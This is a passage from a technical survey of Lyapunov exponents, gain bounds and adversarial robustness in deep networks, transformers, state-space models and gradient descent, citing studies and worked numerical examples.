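In a ReLU network about half of the slopes are 0 and the rest are 1, so χ = s²/2 and the critical value of s² is 2. Over 100 layers, a small difference shrinks to about 0.5% of its initial size if s² = 1.8 and grows by a factor of about 117 if s² = 2.2. In a tanh network, activations stay between −1 and 1, so the growth eventually stops at a distance that doesn't depend on how close the two inputs were.

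In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues described the change between the two regimes as a transition from order to chaos and saw chaos as a source of expressive power. In the chaotic phase, the curvature of the function that a random network computes grows exponentially with depth but not with width.

Networks train best when they are initialized near the transition between the ordered and chaotic phases. Gradients pass backwards through the same Jacobians that carry perturbations forward, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues found that the depth a signal can reach grows without limit as the weight variance approaches its critical value. Xiao and colleagues later used this theory to train convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

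The choice of activation function can also move a network across the transition. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) mixes tanh with Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the exponent changes from negative to positive as the share of Swish rises. Skip connections also affect growth. If a random layer f has zero-mean weights, the block z + f(z) multiplies the squared difference by 1 + χ on average, so differences always grow, but slowly if χ is small. With χ = 0.01, a hundred blocks enlarge a difference by a factor of only 1.6.

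### Ridges between classes

Mean-field theory gives one exponent for all inputs, but a trained network has to be more sensitive at some inputs than at others. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) mapped this variation in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*. They trained fully connected tanh networks to classify points in the plane as inside or outside a circle, using 90% of a set of 40,000 points. All the networks were at least 98% accurate.

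In narrow, deep networks, the largest exponents form a ridge along the decision boundary. Stretching is greatest perpendicular to this ridge, as it is for similar structures that separate two bodies of water in fluid flows. The network has learned to send the two classes to different outputs, which requires strong stretching between them.

Adding layers sharpens the ridge at first, but the product Lλ on it then levels off. Storm and colleagues explain that the network needs only enough amplification to separate neighbouring points of different classes. For example, if two such points are 0.01 apart and their outputs must differ by 2, a factor of 200 is enough. The exponent is then 0.53 with 10 layers and 0.11 with 50, although both networks amplify the difference equally. Lyapunov exponents are therefore a poor way to compare the sensitivity of networks with different depths.

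Widening the layers makes the ridge disappear. A wide network can map the inputs into a space with enough dimensions for its output layer to separate them. Storm and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the hidden weights random and training only the output weights. The classification error fell as the width grew, though it stayed above that of a fully trained network. They computed the exponents only up to the last hidden layer, so the exponents don't include the effect of the output layer.

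Training also centred the distribution of exponents near zero in networks with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons, whether the initial weight variance was below, at or above the critical value. Some inputs still had positive exponents and others negative ones, because the ridge cannot exist without both.

To test whether the pattern extends to images, Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST, where it reached 98.88% accuracy. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often. They also had higher predictive uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the average prediction of ten separately trained networks. Along an attack path that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent was small at first, rose near the decision boundary and fell again on the other side.

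### When a ridge marks the boundary

Not all accurate classifiers have a ridge of high exponents along the decision boundary, but some do. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) derives exact exponents for Gaussian classes with equal variance. If the two classes are equally common, the ideal probability of class 1 is a sigmoid function of αr, where r is the signed distance to the boundary and α is the distance between the class means divided by the shared variance. With α = 2, the slope of this probability is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.21 at a distance of 1 and 0.035 at a distance of 2. The exponent of the map from input to probability therefore has a ridge exactly on the boundary.

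The ridge can disappear if the exponent is computed from the score before the sigmoid. A network trained with cross-entropy ideally computes the score αr, which has slope α everywhere, so all inputs have the same exponent however far they are from the boundary. If training instead minimizes the squared error between the score and the labels ±1, the ideal score is tanh(αr/2), which has a ridge. Storm and colleagues used squared error for their points in the plane, which may have helped make the ridges visible.

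With three classes, the exponent can have a local minimum at the boundary between two of them. On that boundary, the two classes have equal probability a, and the third has probability 1 − 2a. Along a path across the boundary, the exponent has a local maximum there if a is above about 0.379, and a local minimum if a is below that value, which happens close to where all three classes meet. A small trained network matched the theory at a = 0.35 and a = 0.40. Panahi and colleagues believe that nobody had reported such a minimum before.

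Exponents measured at a hidden layer can also mislead, because the network's output may not depend on all of the stretching there. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden features, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), of which the classifier uses only the first. At the decision boundary, x₁ = 0, the hidden layer stretches differences by a factor of 1.01. At x₁ = 1 the factor is 2.04, but it is only 0.42 for the feature the classifier uses, so a map of hidden-layer exponents would highlight the area around x₁ = 1 instead of the boundary.

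They therefore propose fine-tuning the network to reduce the stretching that the classifier does not use and concentrate the rest near the decision boundary. On a two-dimensional data set of two interlocking crescents, 19.2% of the test points initially had more hidden stretching than the nearest boundary point. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.12%, with almost no change in accuracy. It makes the exponents easier to interpret, but it is designed to preserve the decision boundary, so it should do little to move the boundary away from the data.

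### The susceptibility ratio

An exponent at one input can flag that input, but comparing whole networks requires an average. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed one based on attacks of finite size. For an input x and an adversarial perturbation δ, the ratio is

ψ = |h(x) − h(x + δ)| / |δ|

where h(x) is the network's vector of class scores. The susceptibility ratio Ψ of a network is the geometric mean of ψ over many inputs and perturbation sizes. This measure needs no decision boundary, so it also applies to networks that are not classifiers.

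Kent generated the perturbations by taking five gradient steps to maximize the change in the output. In an 18-layer ResNet, an average perturbation grew by a factor of 747, an exponent of ln(747)/18, or about 0.37 per layer. When the size of the perturbation changed by three orders of magnitude, ψ stayed fairly stable.

The factor of 747 is large partly because Kent measures length as the root mean square of a vector's entries, and the input has far more entries than the output, which has one score for each of 101 kinds of food. With the usual 224 by 224 pixels, this makes the factor about 39 times larger than in the ordinary ℓ2 norm. In that norm, the factor would be about 19, and the exponent would be less than half as large.

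Kent then compared convolutional networks of different depths and widths, first with random weights and random inputs, then after training on food photographs. The table gives Ψ for the narrowest and widest networks:

| Layers | Random, 32 channels | Random, 256 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
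| 8 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 92 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96 | 49 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

In random networks, the ratio grows roughly exponentially up to 32 layers. In trained networks it grows much more slowly, and width has no clear effect. In both kinds, the ratio drops at 64 layers, which Kent does not explain. Among trained ResNets, the ratio rises only from 781 with 18 layers to 847 with 152.

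Training appears to make the networks hundreds of times more sensitive, but this comparison changes the inputs as well as the weights. The comparison also depends on the scale of the scores, and cross-entropy training favors large scores for the correct class. Some of the increase may come from larger margins, which make it harder for a perturbation to cause a misclassification.

Even so, Ψ predicted accuracy under attack well in these experiments, with a correlation of −0.911 at a radius of 0.01. This suggests that Ψ could help rank similar networks trained in the same way. However, both quantities were computed with the same five-step attack, so a network with misleading gradients would appear robust on both. A stronger test would compare Ψ with accuracy under a gradient-free attack.

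Kent also divides the distance from the scores to the nearest tie by Ψ to get an "approximated robustness radius". If the scores are 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1, the distance to a tie between the top two is 0.474 in the root-mean-square norm, and Ψ = 25 gives a radius of 0.019. The formula resembles the margin certificate, but it replaces the largest possible ratio with an average. Kent concedes that this substantially overestimates the certified radius, but he still describes an input as very probably safe within the approximated radius. That is hard to justify, because an average ratio is by definition too low for many inputs.

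### Does depth make networks less robust?

Kent concludes that adding layers increases a network's vulnerability faster than its accuracy, but his results support this only for networks with up to 32 layers and no skip connections. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also found residual networks more robust than plain networks of the same depth and width, with some exceptions among shallow ones. Rahnama and colleagues had claimed that depth makes no difference in plain networks, but their argument relied on a bound that their own measurements exceed.

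Studies of adversarially trained networks, by contrast, have linked depth to greater robustness. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that ImageNet ResNets became more robust with more layers, even at depths where ordinary networks had stopped gaining accuracy on clean images. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.96 percentage points higher for a 46-layer network than for a wider 28-layer network that took about as long to train. With additional training data, the difference was 0.66 points.

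Robustness also depends on where a network's layers are placed. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) improved the robustness of large adversarially trained networks by making their last stage shallower or narrower. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found no substantial correlation between robustness and total depth or width, but networks requiring equal computation differed greatly in robustness depending on how their layers were distributed over the stages. According to *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), wider networks can be less stable under perturbation, even though earlier studies had found that they have higher robust accuracy.

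These findings are compatible if the effect of extra layers depends on how the network is trained. Ordinary training does not penalize sensitivity, so a deeper network may amplify perturbations more. Adversarial training penalizes harmful amplification directly, and the additional layers can then help to fit a more complicated robust function. Depth raises the amplification a network could have, as the product of the layers' gains also shows, but its actual amplification depends on the trained weights.

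### Recurrent networks and networks close to zero

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and can run for much longer than a feedforward network, so its exponents come closer to the classical limit. Researchers can compute the whole spectrum, with one exponent for each singular value, as in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020). The largest exponent gives the fastest growth rate, and the signs of the exponents show how many directions grow and how many shrink.

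During training, gradients that pass back through hundreds of time steps explode if the network's Lyapunov exponents are well above zero and vanish if they are well below it. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) describes Engelken's "gradient flossing" method, which periodically pushes the exponents towards zero during training to prevent both problems.

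Researchers have since applied the same idea to feedforward networks again. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, computed exponents for 80 published ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. All had positive exponents, and classifiers with exponents closer to zero tended to be more accurate. Newer training recipes for the same architectures raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 points and usually lowered the largest singular value. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) similarly found that the largest exponent was about 0.1 in accurate models that apply self-attention repeatedly.

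Part of the correlation could come from dividing by depth. In Kent's table, the trained 64-layer network with 32 channels amplifies perturbations 3.5 times as much as the two-layer one, but its exponent is only 0.12, compared with 3.2 for the two-layer network. Vock and Meisel were aware of this and found that the singular value without the division also predicts accuracy. That value still depends on the scale of the class scores. A correlation across published models also cannot separate the exponent's relationship with accuracy from that of everything else that improved over the same decade.

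Their training experiments are better evidence of a causal effect. They added a penalty on the squared difference between the exponent and a target value, and accuracy on MNIST was highest when the exponent was close to zero. This held for four ways of choosing the initial weights. The robustness they report is to the choice of initial weights, not to adversarial perturbations.

Negative exponents can be harmful. In another experiment, they repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output. After about 25 generations, its exponents abruptly became negative, its images lost their variety, and a classifier could identify the digits in them no better than chance.

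### Suppressing exponents to gain robustness

Kuehn and Wöhrer tried to use Lyapunov exponents against adversarial attacks. They trained neural ODEs with two state variables on 4,000 points from two interlocking crescents and ran them for T = 10. The exponents formed ridges close to the decision boundary but not exactly on it, because the calculation left out the final linear layer. Most of the strong stretching occurred early, when the flow straightened the curved boundary.

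They then added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss. When the penalty covered the whole run, exponents fell almost everywhere, but in one example the predictions barely changed. The flow separated the classes less, and the final layer's thresholds moved closer together to compensate. A network can therefore have much smaller exponents and be just as easy to attack.

Restricting the penalty to the early part of the run, up to T = 2 in that example, instead widened the strip of inputs with low prediction confidence and removed the ridge near the centre. Kuehn and Wöhrer regard this as an improvement in robustness because the network makes fewer confident mistakes near the boundary. They did not report accuracy under attack. A wider strip could help a system that rejects uncertain inputs, but the distance from an input to the boundary may not have changed.

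### Infinitesimal and finite perturbations

The exponent describes the network's slope at one input, but an attacker can move the input a finite distance. In the cubic equation with T = 5, the input 0.05 has an exponent of −0.21, so very small changes shrink to about a third of their size, but the basin boundary is only 0.05 away. At T = 10 the exponent is −1.10, which makes the input look much safer, but the boundary is still 0.05 away. The exponent is lower because the peak of positive exponents has narrowed and now extends only 0.0013 to either side of zero.

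Accounting for the margin does not solve the problem. Panahi and colleagues define a linear robustness radius as the size of the score divided by the length of its gradient. For the straight score αr, this radius equals the distance to the boundary. For the cubic equation at x₀ = 0.05 and T = 5, the score is 0.991 and the slope is 0.354, so the linear radius is 2.8, which is 56 times the true distance. The radius is too large because it uses only the slope at the input, and the function becomes much steeper on the way to the boundary.

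A proof must account for the largest value of σ₁ over the whole ball of allowed perturbations. This value is the local gain, which methods such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local bound from above. Measuring exponents at sampled points can only bound it from below, and the samples can easily miss a narrow region where σ₁ is large. For example, the local gain within 0.1 of the input 0.05 is 148, but measuring at the input itself gives only 0.354.

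Exponents are also unreliable for detecting images that an attacker has already changed. Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018), in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, treated an image's pixels as a time series and found that the exponents of that series could distinguish original from attacked images for one kind of perturbation. These exponents describe the image, not the network. Kent objects to such detectors because an adversarial image need not be an especially sensitive starting point for another attack. The path from 9 to 4 in Storm and colleagues' experiment supports this objection because the exponent fell again once the image had crossed the boundary.

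Exponents are more useful for ranking unaltered inputs by likely fragility. For the cubic equation at T = 5, the exponent is −0.21 for the input 0.05 and −1.58 for 0.5, which correctly ranks 0.05 as more fragile. On MNIST, exponents helped identify images that the network was more likely to get wrong. A tester can use such a ranking to choose which inputs to attack more strongly or give to a verifier first.

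## Transformers and language models as dynamical systems

Most language models are transformers, which process a whole sequence of vectors at once. Such a model can contain three dynamical systems. The first runs over the layers of one forward pass, and its state is the set of vectors for the words read so far. The second is text generation, and its state is the text itself, because the model appends each new word to its own input. The third exists only in models that repeat a block of layers or carry a memory from word to word, and its state is the vector that this recurrence updates.

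### Tokens as interacting particles

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector xᵢ. Its central operation, attention, mixes these vectors. Token i gives token j the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩ / Σ exp⟨Qxᵢ, Kxₗ⟩, with the sum over all tokens l

where Q and K are learned matrices. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ is a weighted average of the tokens. The layer multiplies this average by a third matrix V, adds the result to xᵢ and normalizes the sum. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, writes a simplified layer as

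xᵢ → (xᵢ + ηV Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ) / ‖xᵢ + ηV Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ‖

with a step size η. Each token then behaves like a particle on a sphere. If V is the identity, the other tokens pull it towards their weighted average. Control engineers study similar "consensus" models of agents that repeatedly average their positions, though usually with weights that do not depend on the positions.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, showed that tokens in such models tend to form clusters, and that the type of limit depends on the eigenvalues of V. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved a stronger result for causal attention, the kind that text generators use, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In their model, token k follows

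dxₖ/dt = Pₖ(V Σ aₖⱼxⱼ), with the sum over j ≤ k

where Pₖ removes the component along xₖ and so keeps the token on the unit sphere. Their theorem assumes that V is the identity and that Q and K are any fixed matrices. For almost every choice of starting vectors, all tokens then converge to the starting position of the first token.

The case of two tokens shows why. The first token attends only to itself, so the pull on it points along its own vector. P₁ removes that pull, and the token never moves. If the second token is at an angle θ from the first and gives it attention weight a, then dθ/dt = −a sin θ. Since a is always positive, θ falls to 0 unless it starts at exactly 180 degrees, which is the kind of exception that "almost every" excludes.

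### How much of a transformer the theorem covers

The theorem leaves out the feedforward network that follows attention in each layer and transforms every token separately. It also assumes only one attention computation, or head, per layer, whereas real layers run several in parallel. It further assumes infinite depth, with the same weights throughout. Altafini adds that models of this kind usually ignore the encoding of word positions and simplify the normalization.

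Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. According to Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, causal attention still reaches consensus with any number of heads if V is the identity in all of them. With one head and a symmetric V that changes with depth, the tokens instead gather near the eigenvector for V's largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvector moves as V changes.

The assumption that V is the identity matters a great deal. Suppose V is symmetric, with largest eigenvalue 1 in the direction ξ and all other eigenvalues equal to 0.9. Put the first token at ξ and the second close to −ξ. A small deviation of the second token from −ξ then grows at the rate

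0.9(1 − a) − (1 − 2a) = 1.1a − 0.1

so it shrinks whenever a is below about 0.09, and the tokens stay on opposite sides of the sphere. With V equal to the identity the rate would be a, which is positive, and the second token would leave −ξ. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that if all the eigenvalues of V are positive and different, causal attention generally sends each token to ξ or −ξ. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) analyses this case. Altafini shows that such a split can also be stable when every token attends to every other, alongside the consensus at ξ.

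The step size also matters, as it does in residual networks. When all tokens are equal, the simplified layer maps x to x + ηVx and rescales the result. If V has eigenvalues 1 and −3, a step of η = 0.1 multiplies the two components by 1.1 and 0.7, so the tokens turn towards the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. With η = 1.5, the factors are 2.5 and −3.5, so the tokens align with the other eigenvector instead and flip to the opposite side of the sphere at every layer. Altafini's theorem for equal attention weights therefore includes a limit on the step size.

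### Clusters that outlast the network

A real transformer may have too few layers to reach the limit. If Q and K make the attention weights proportional to exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩), a larger β makes attention more selective. With β = 9 and two tokens at a right angle, the second token gives the first a weight of about 0.00012 and initially moves at about 0.00012 radians per unit of time.

With more tokens, nearby ones merge quickly, while distant groups have little effect on each other. Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64. By time 150, the tokens had formed seven clusters, which barely moved until at least time 500. The time needed to reach a single cluster grows at least exponentially with √β. Since time represents depth, Karagodin and colleagues consider these long-lived clusters more relevant in practice than the final state.

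Rodríguez Abella and colleagues tested two trained models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B. To make the models deeper, they fed the vectors from the last layer back into the first. They used 100 prompts of 200 random tokens each and measured 1 minus the average cosine between the first token's vector and each token's vector. This number went to zero with both trained and random weights, and with or without the feedforward networks. An ordinary English sentence still decoded to various words after one pass through GPT-2 XL, but after four passes every position decoded to "The".

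Altafini tested ALBERT, a model that uses the same weights in every layer. When he removed its feedforward networks and used the simplified normalization, the tokens converged to the direction his theory predicts.

The GPT experiments show that complete models also tend to collapse, but only at depths greater than those used in practice. These models were not trained to take their own final vectors as input. Collapse also would not make a model robust, because in the theorem's limit a change to the first token moves all n tokens by the same amount, although changes to later tokens disappear. If the size of a change is measured as the square root of the sum of squares over all tokens, the map from starting to final vectors has a gain of √n.

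### Why attention has no finite global gain

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For example, suppose three scalar tokens xᵢ equal 0, s and −s, with V = 1 and the weight token i gives token j proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). The token at 0 weights all three equally, so its output is 0. With s = 10, moving this token to 0.1 shifts its attention strongly towards s, and its output jumps to about 5.8.

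The derivative of this output with respect to the token's own value is 1/3 + 2s²/3 when that value is 0. It equals 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without bound as s increases. The weights depend on products of inputs, so they shift more abruptly from one token to another when the inputs are larger.

If every token has length at most R, the gain is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens it is at most

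√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where A = KᵀQ/√k and k is the number of entries in each query and key vector Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ. For causal attention, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. With ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R all equal to 1, the first bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000, so a text 100 times as long has a bound about 10 times as high.

The gain can actually grow with √n, because if all n tokens attend to the same one, moving that token moves every output. When V is the identity, Castin and colleagues prove that the gain is at least √(n − 1)/2 up to a certain sequence length. They find that GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier language model, never exceed this length in practice. They also give an upper bound that doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with ‖A‖R² and is above 10⁸⁹ when ‖A‖R² = 100.

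Castin and colleagues computed the norm of an attention layer's Jacobian on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a passage had to be 16 times as long for the norm to double. This was slower than the √n growth they found on inputs constructed to be sensitive. In the trained GPT-2, the norm could grow even faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors. These measurements are a weak basis for extrapolating to current models, which read texts far longer than 100 tokens.

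Normalization layers supply the bound R, but they can also amplify perturbations. For example, dividing a vector of length 0.01 by its length enlarges small perpendicular changes a hundredfold. Brau and colleagues point out that the gain of standard layer normalization grows without limit as the variance of a token's entries approaches zero.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes the restriction to bounded inputs as harmless in practice, because a model can receive only finitely many different inputs. This ensures that a finite bound exists, but a certificate also requires the bound to be small.

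### Training transformers with a gain limit

One way to obtain a finite global gain is to replace the inner product in the attention weights with −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖², but Brau and colleagues note that the bound still worsens with sequence length. Another design, LipsFormer, uses cosine similarity for the attention weights and replaces layer normalization with a step that only subtracts the mean.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) tested several finite-gain transformers on image classification with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and none had higher certified accuracy than a LiResNet. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention with a shift of some channels, as LipNeXt later did.

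For language, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept attention but divided the inner products by the dimension d instead of its square root. They removed layer normalization and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. For a network with N residual blocks, they also replaced x + block(x) with

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

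If every block has a gain of at most 1, so does the whole network. But the bound on the network's gain grows quickly once the blocks' gains exceed 1. With 24 blocks of gain 100, it is 10⁴⁸.

Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million weights on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. The baseline has no finite bound.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Bound on the gain | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
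|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | – | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 61 |
| Gain-limited | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| Gain-limited | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| Gain-limited | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful as a certificate. The true gain is probably far lower, because the bound assumes the worst case in every layer, including activations as large as the weights allow, while the activations that Newhouse and colleagues measured were small. They left tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work.

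A much smaller model trained on Shakespeare, with three layers and about 2 million weights, did better, reaching 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline that may not have been well tuned. Its accuracy is not comparable with that of the model trained on internet text, because predicting Shakespeare one character at a time is far easier than predicting tokens of internet text.

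The weight limits made training more stable. The 145-million-weight model could train without layer normalization, whereas the same model without weight limits diverged. The evidence on adversarial robustness comes from two small, fully connected image classifiers. Both were about 45% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the one with a gain bound of 15.2 kept more accuracy under larger ℓ2 perturbations than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

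### Text generation as a feedback loop

To generate text, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and processes the longer text. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues compare this to a feedback loop. The loop's state is a piece of text, which cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, so a Jacobian over the layers does not describe the loop.

Picking a token makes the loop discontinuous. Suppose the two best tokens have scores of 5.01 and 5.00, and the model always picks the higher one. Raising the second score by 0.02 changes the chosen token, and the model then continues a different text. A small network gain makes such a switch less likely but cannot rule it out. The margin certificate could still prove that a continuation stays the same, but it would have to hold at every step. If a disturbance had a 0.1% chance of changing each token, independently of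 the others, the chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens would be about 63%.

Text can also converge when a language model repeatedly processes its own output. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The texts settled into stable cycles, some of which alternated between two wordings. The paper also proposes a way to break the cycles while preserving the meaning.

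If a model always gives the same answer to the same text and text length is limited, it must eventually repeat itself, because there are only finitely many texts. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so this cannot explain short cycles. The paper also found cycles when the models chose words more randomly, where the argument does not apply. The cycles are evidence that the models strongly favor certain wordings. They are little evidence of how sensitive the models are to the prompt, since texts with different meanings should end up in different cycles.

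### Looped models and state-space models

Experiments that loop GPT-2 use a model built for a single pass, but some language models are trained to repeat a block of layers. Many of these models receive the original input again at each repetition, as equilibrium networks do.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. The model starts from a random state and applies the same block of layers a variable number of times. In their plots for selected texts, the states of many tokens approached a fixed point, but some circled and others kept drifting. A model can therefore give useful answers without all of its states settling. The plots show only particular trajectories, so they do not bound the effect of changing a word.

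State-space models have an explicit recurrence along the text. At token i, a layer with input zᵢ updates its memory c by

cᵢ = A(zᵢ)cᵢ₋₁ + B(zᵢ)zᵢ

and outputs C(zᵢ)cᵢ. In Mamba, the best-known model of this type, A is diagonal and its entries lie between 0 and 1. If two copies of the layer start with different memories but read the same inputs, each component of the difference shrinks at every step. An entry that stays at 0.99 leaves 37% of the difference after 100 tokens, and one that stays at 0.9 leaves less than 0.003%. Faster convergence thus also means faster forgetting.

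This stability does not limit the effect of changing an input, because A depends on the input. Suppose one entry of A is 0.99 and each token adds 1 to the corresponding memory, which then approaches 100. A single token that sets the entry to 0 erases almost all of that memory, and 37% of the difference this makes remains 100 tokens later. A is designed to depend on the input so that the model can discard information in this way.

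Control theory has been applied to state-space models at least once, contrary to what Rodríguez Abella and colleagues write. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that Mamba's recurrence is stable and report that Mamba tolerates low-precision fine-tuning better than transformers do. Their result concerns small numerical errors, which fit the assumptions of a stability theorem much better than a changed word does. Many recent models combine state-space layers with attention, so their overall gain also depends on the attention layers.

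### Norm certificates and edits to text

A robustness certificate defined by a norm covers every input within some distance of the original. For images, these inputs include many slightly altered pictures that an attacker could submit. For text, the distance is measured between token vectors, and only certain vectors correspond to tokens. If the nearest other token is 0.5 away and the certified radius is 0.3, the certificate is correct but covers no text except the original.

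Replacing one word can change the input substantially. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by its largest root-mean-square size at any position. They limit the vectors for input tokens to size 1, so two perpendicular vectors of full size are √2 apart. Even in the model with a gain bound of 10, the bound allows one such replacement to change the scores by about 14 in the same measure. Inserting a word is harder to describe this way because it shifts every later word and makes the two texts differ in length.

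Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and can have similar vectors, but swapping them reverses a review's verdict. A faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original. A classifier guaranteed to give the same answer throughout a large ball could therefore be wrong on some texts inside it, and the guarantee would still not cover many harmless rewordings outside it.

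For text, it makes more sense to specify the allowed edits directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 100-token text has about 5 million versions with one token replaced, and testing them all is slow but feasible. Replacing two tokens gives about 10¹³ versions, which is too many to test individually, so a proof has to cover many at once.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace each word in a text with one from a list of similar words. If each of 20 words has five alternatives, the attacker can produce 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, texts. For a classifier that adds up a score for each word, the worst text has the worst choice at each position, so 120 word scores are enough to find it. For neural networks, Jia and colleagues enclose the vectors of each word's alternatives in a box and use interval bound propagation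 to bound the output for all combinations. On film reviews, their networks were about 75% accurate under adversarial substitutions, far better than networks with ordinary training.

Interval bounds become loose in large networks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids them with a form of randomized smoothing that replaces words at random instead of adding noise. Like smoothing for images, it works with any classifier, including a large transformer.

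Both kinds of certificate depend on the list of substitutions. They do not cover synonyms missing from the list or changes in word order, and if the list contains a word that changes the meaning, they may certify an answer that is no longer correct. They are also designed for classifiers, which have a fixed set of answers. Certifying a text generator would require a precise definition of an acceptable output, and the certificate would have to cover every continuation the model could produce.

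## Gradient descent as a dynamical system

In the cases so far, the weights stayed fixed while the activations or the text changed, even where Rahnama and colleagues called the weights a state. During training the weights change, and control theory can help explain whether they converge.

### The loss as a Lyapunov function

With very small steps, gradient descent follows the gradient flow dw/dt = −∇ℒ(w), where w is the vector of weights and ℒ the loss. By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

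dℒ/dt = ⟨∇ℒ(w), dw/dt⟩ = −‖∇ℒ(w)‖²

so it never rises. The usual losses are also non-negative, which makes the loss a Lyapunov function for its own gradient flow. Near an isolated local minimum, the loss minus its value there proves that the minimum is stable.

The same equation limits how long the gradient can stay large. The integral of ‖∇ℒ‖² over time cannot exceed the initial loss. If the loss starts at 2.3, the gradient norm is at most 0.048 at some moment in the first 1,000 units of time.

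The gradient can be small even when the weights aren't near a minimum. The cubic equation dx/dt = x − x³ is the gradient flow for the loss (x² − 1)²/4, and a trajectory that starts at the local maximum x = 0 stays there. With many weights, a trajectory can also slow down near a saddle point or settle in a poor local minimum.

The loss may have no minimum. With one weight and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−w)), gradient flow increases w forever. After 1,000 units of time, a weight that started at 0 has reached about 6.9 and the loss is about 0.001, but no finite weight brings the loss to zero. *LyaNet* uses a stronger condition that would also prevent gradient descent from getting stuck above zero loss. If ‖∇ℒ‖² were at least κℒ everywhere, the loss would fall at least as fast as e^(−κt). This condition is much harder to establish for a real network.

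### The limit on the step size

Take a single weight with the loss ½a(w − w*)², where a is the curvature and w* the minimum. Gradient descent subtracts τ times the gradient at each step, where τ is the step size. The gradient here is a(w − w*), so one step gives

w − w* → (1 − τa)(w − w*)

The error shrinks if 1 − τa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/τ. With a step size of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. The table shows what happens to an initial error of 1:

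| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of the error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
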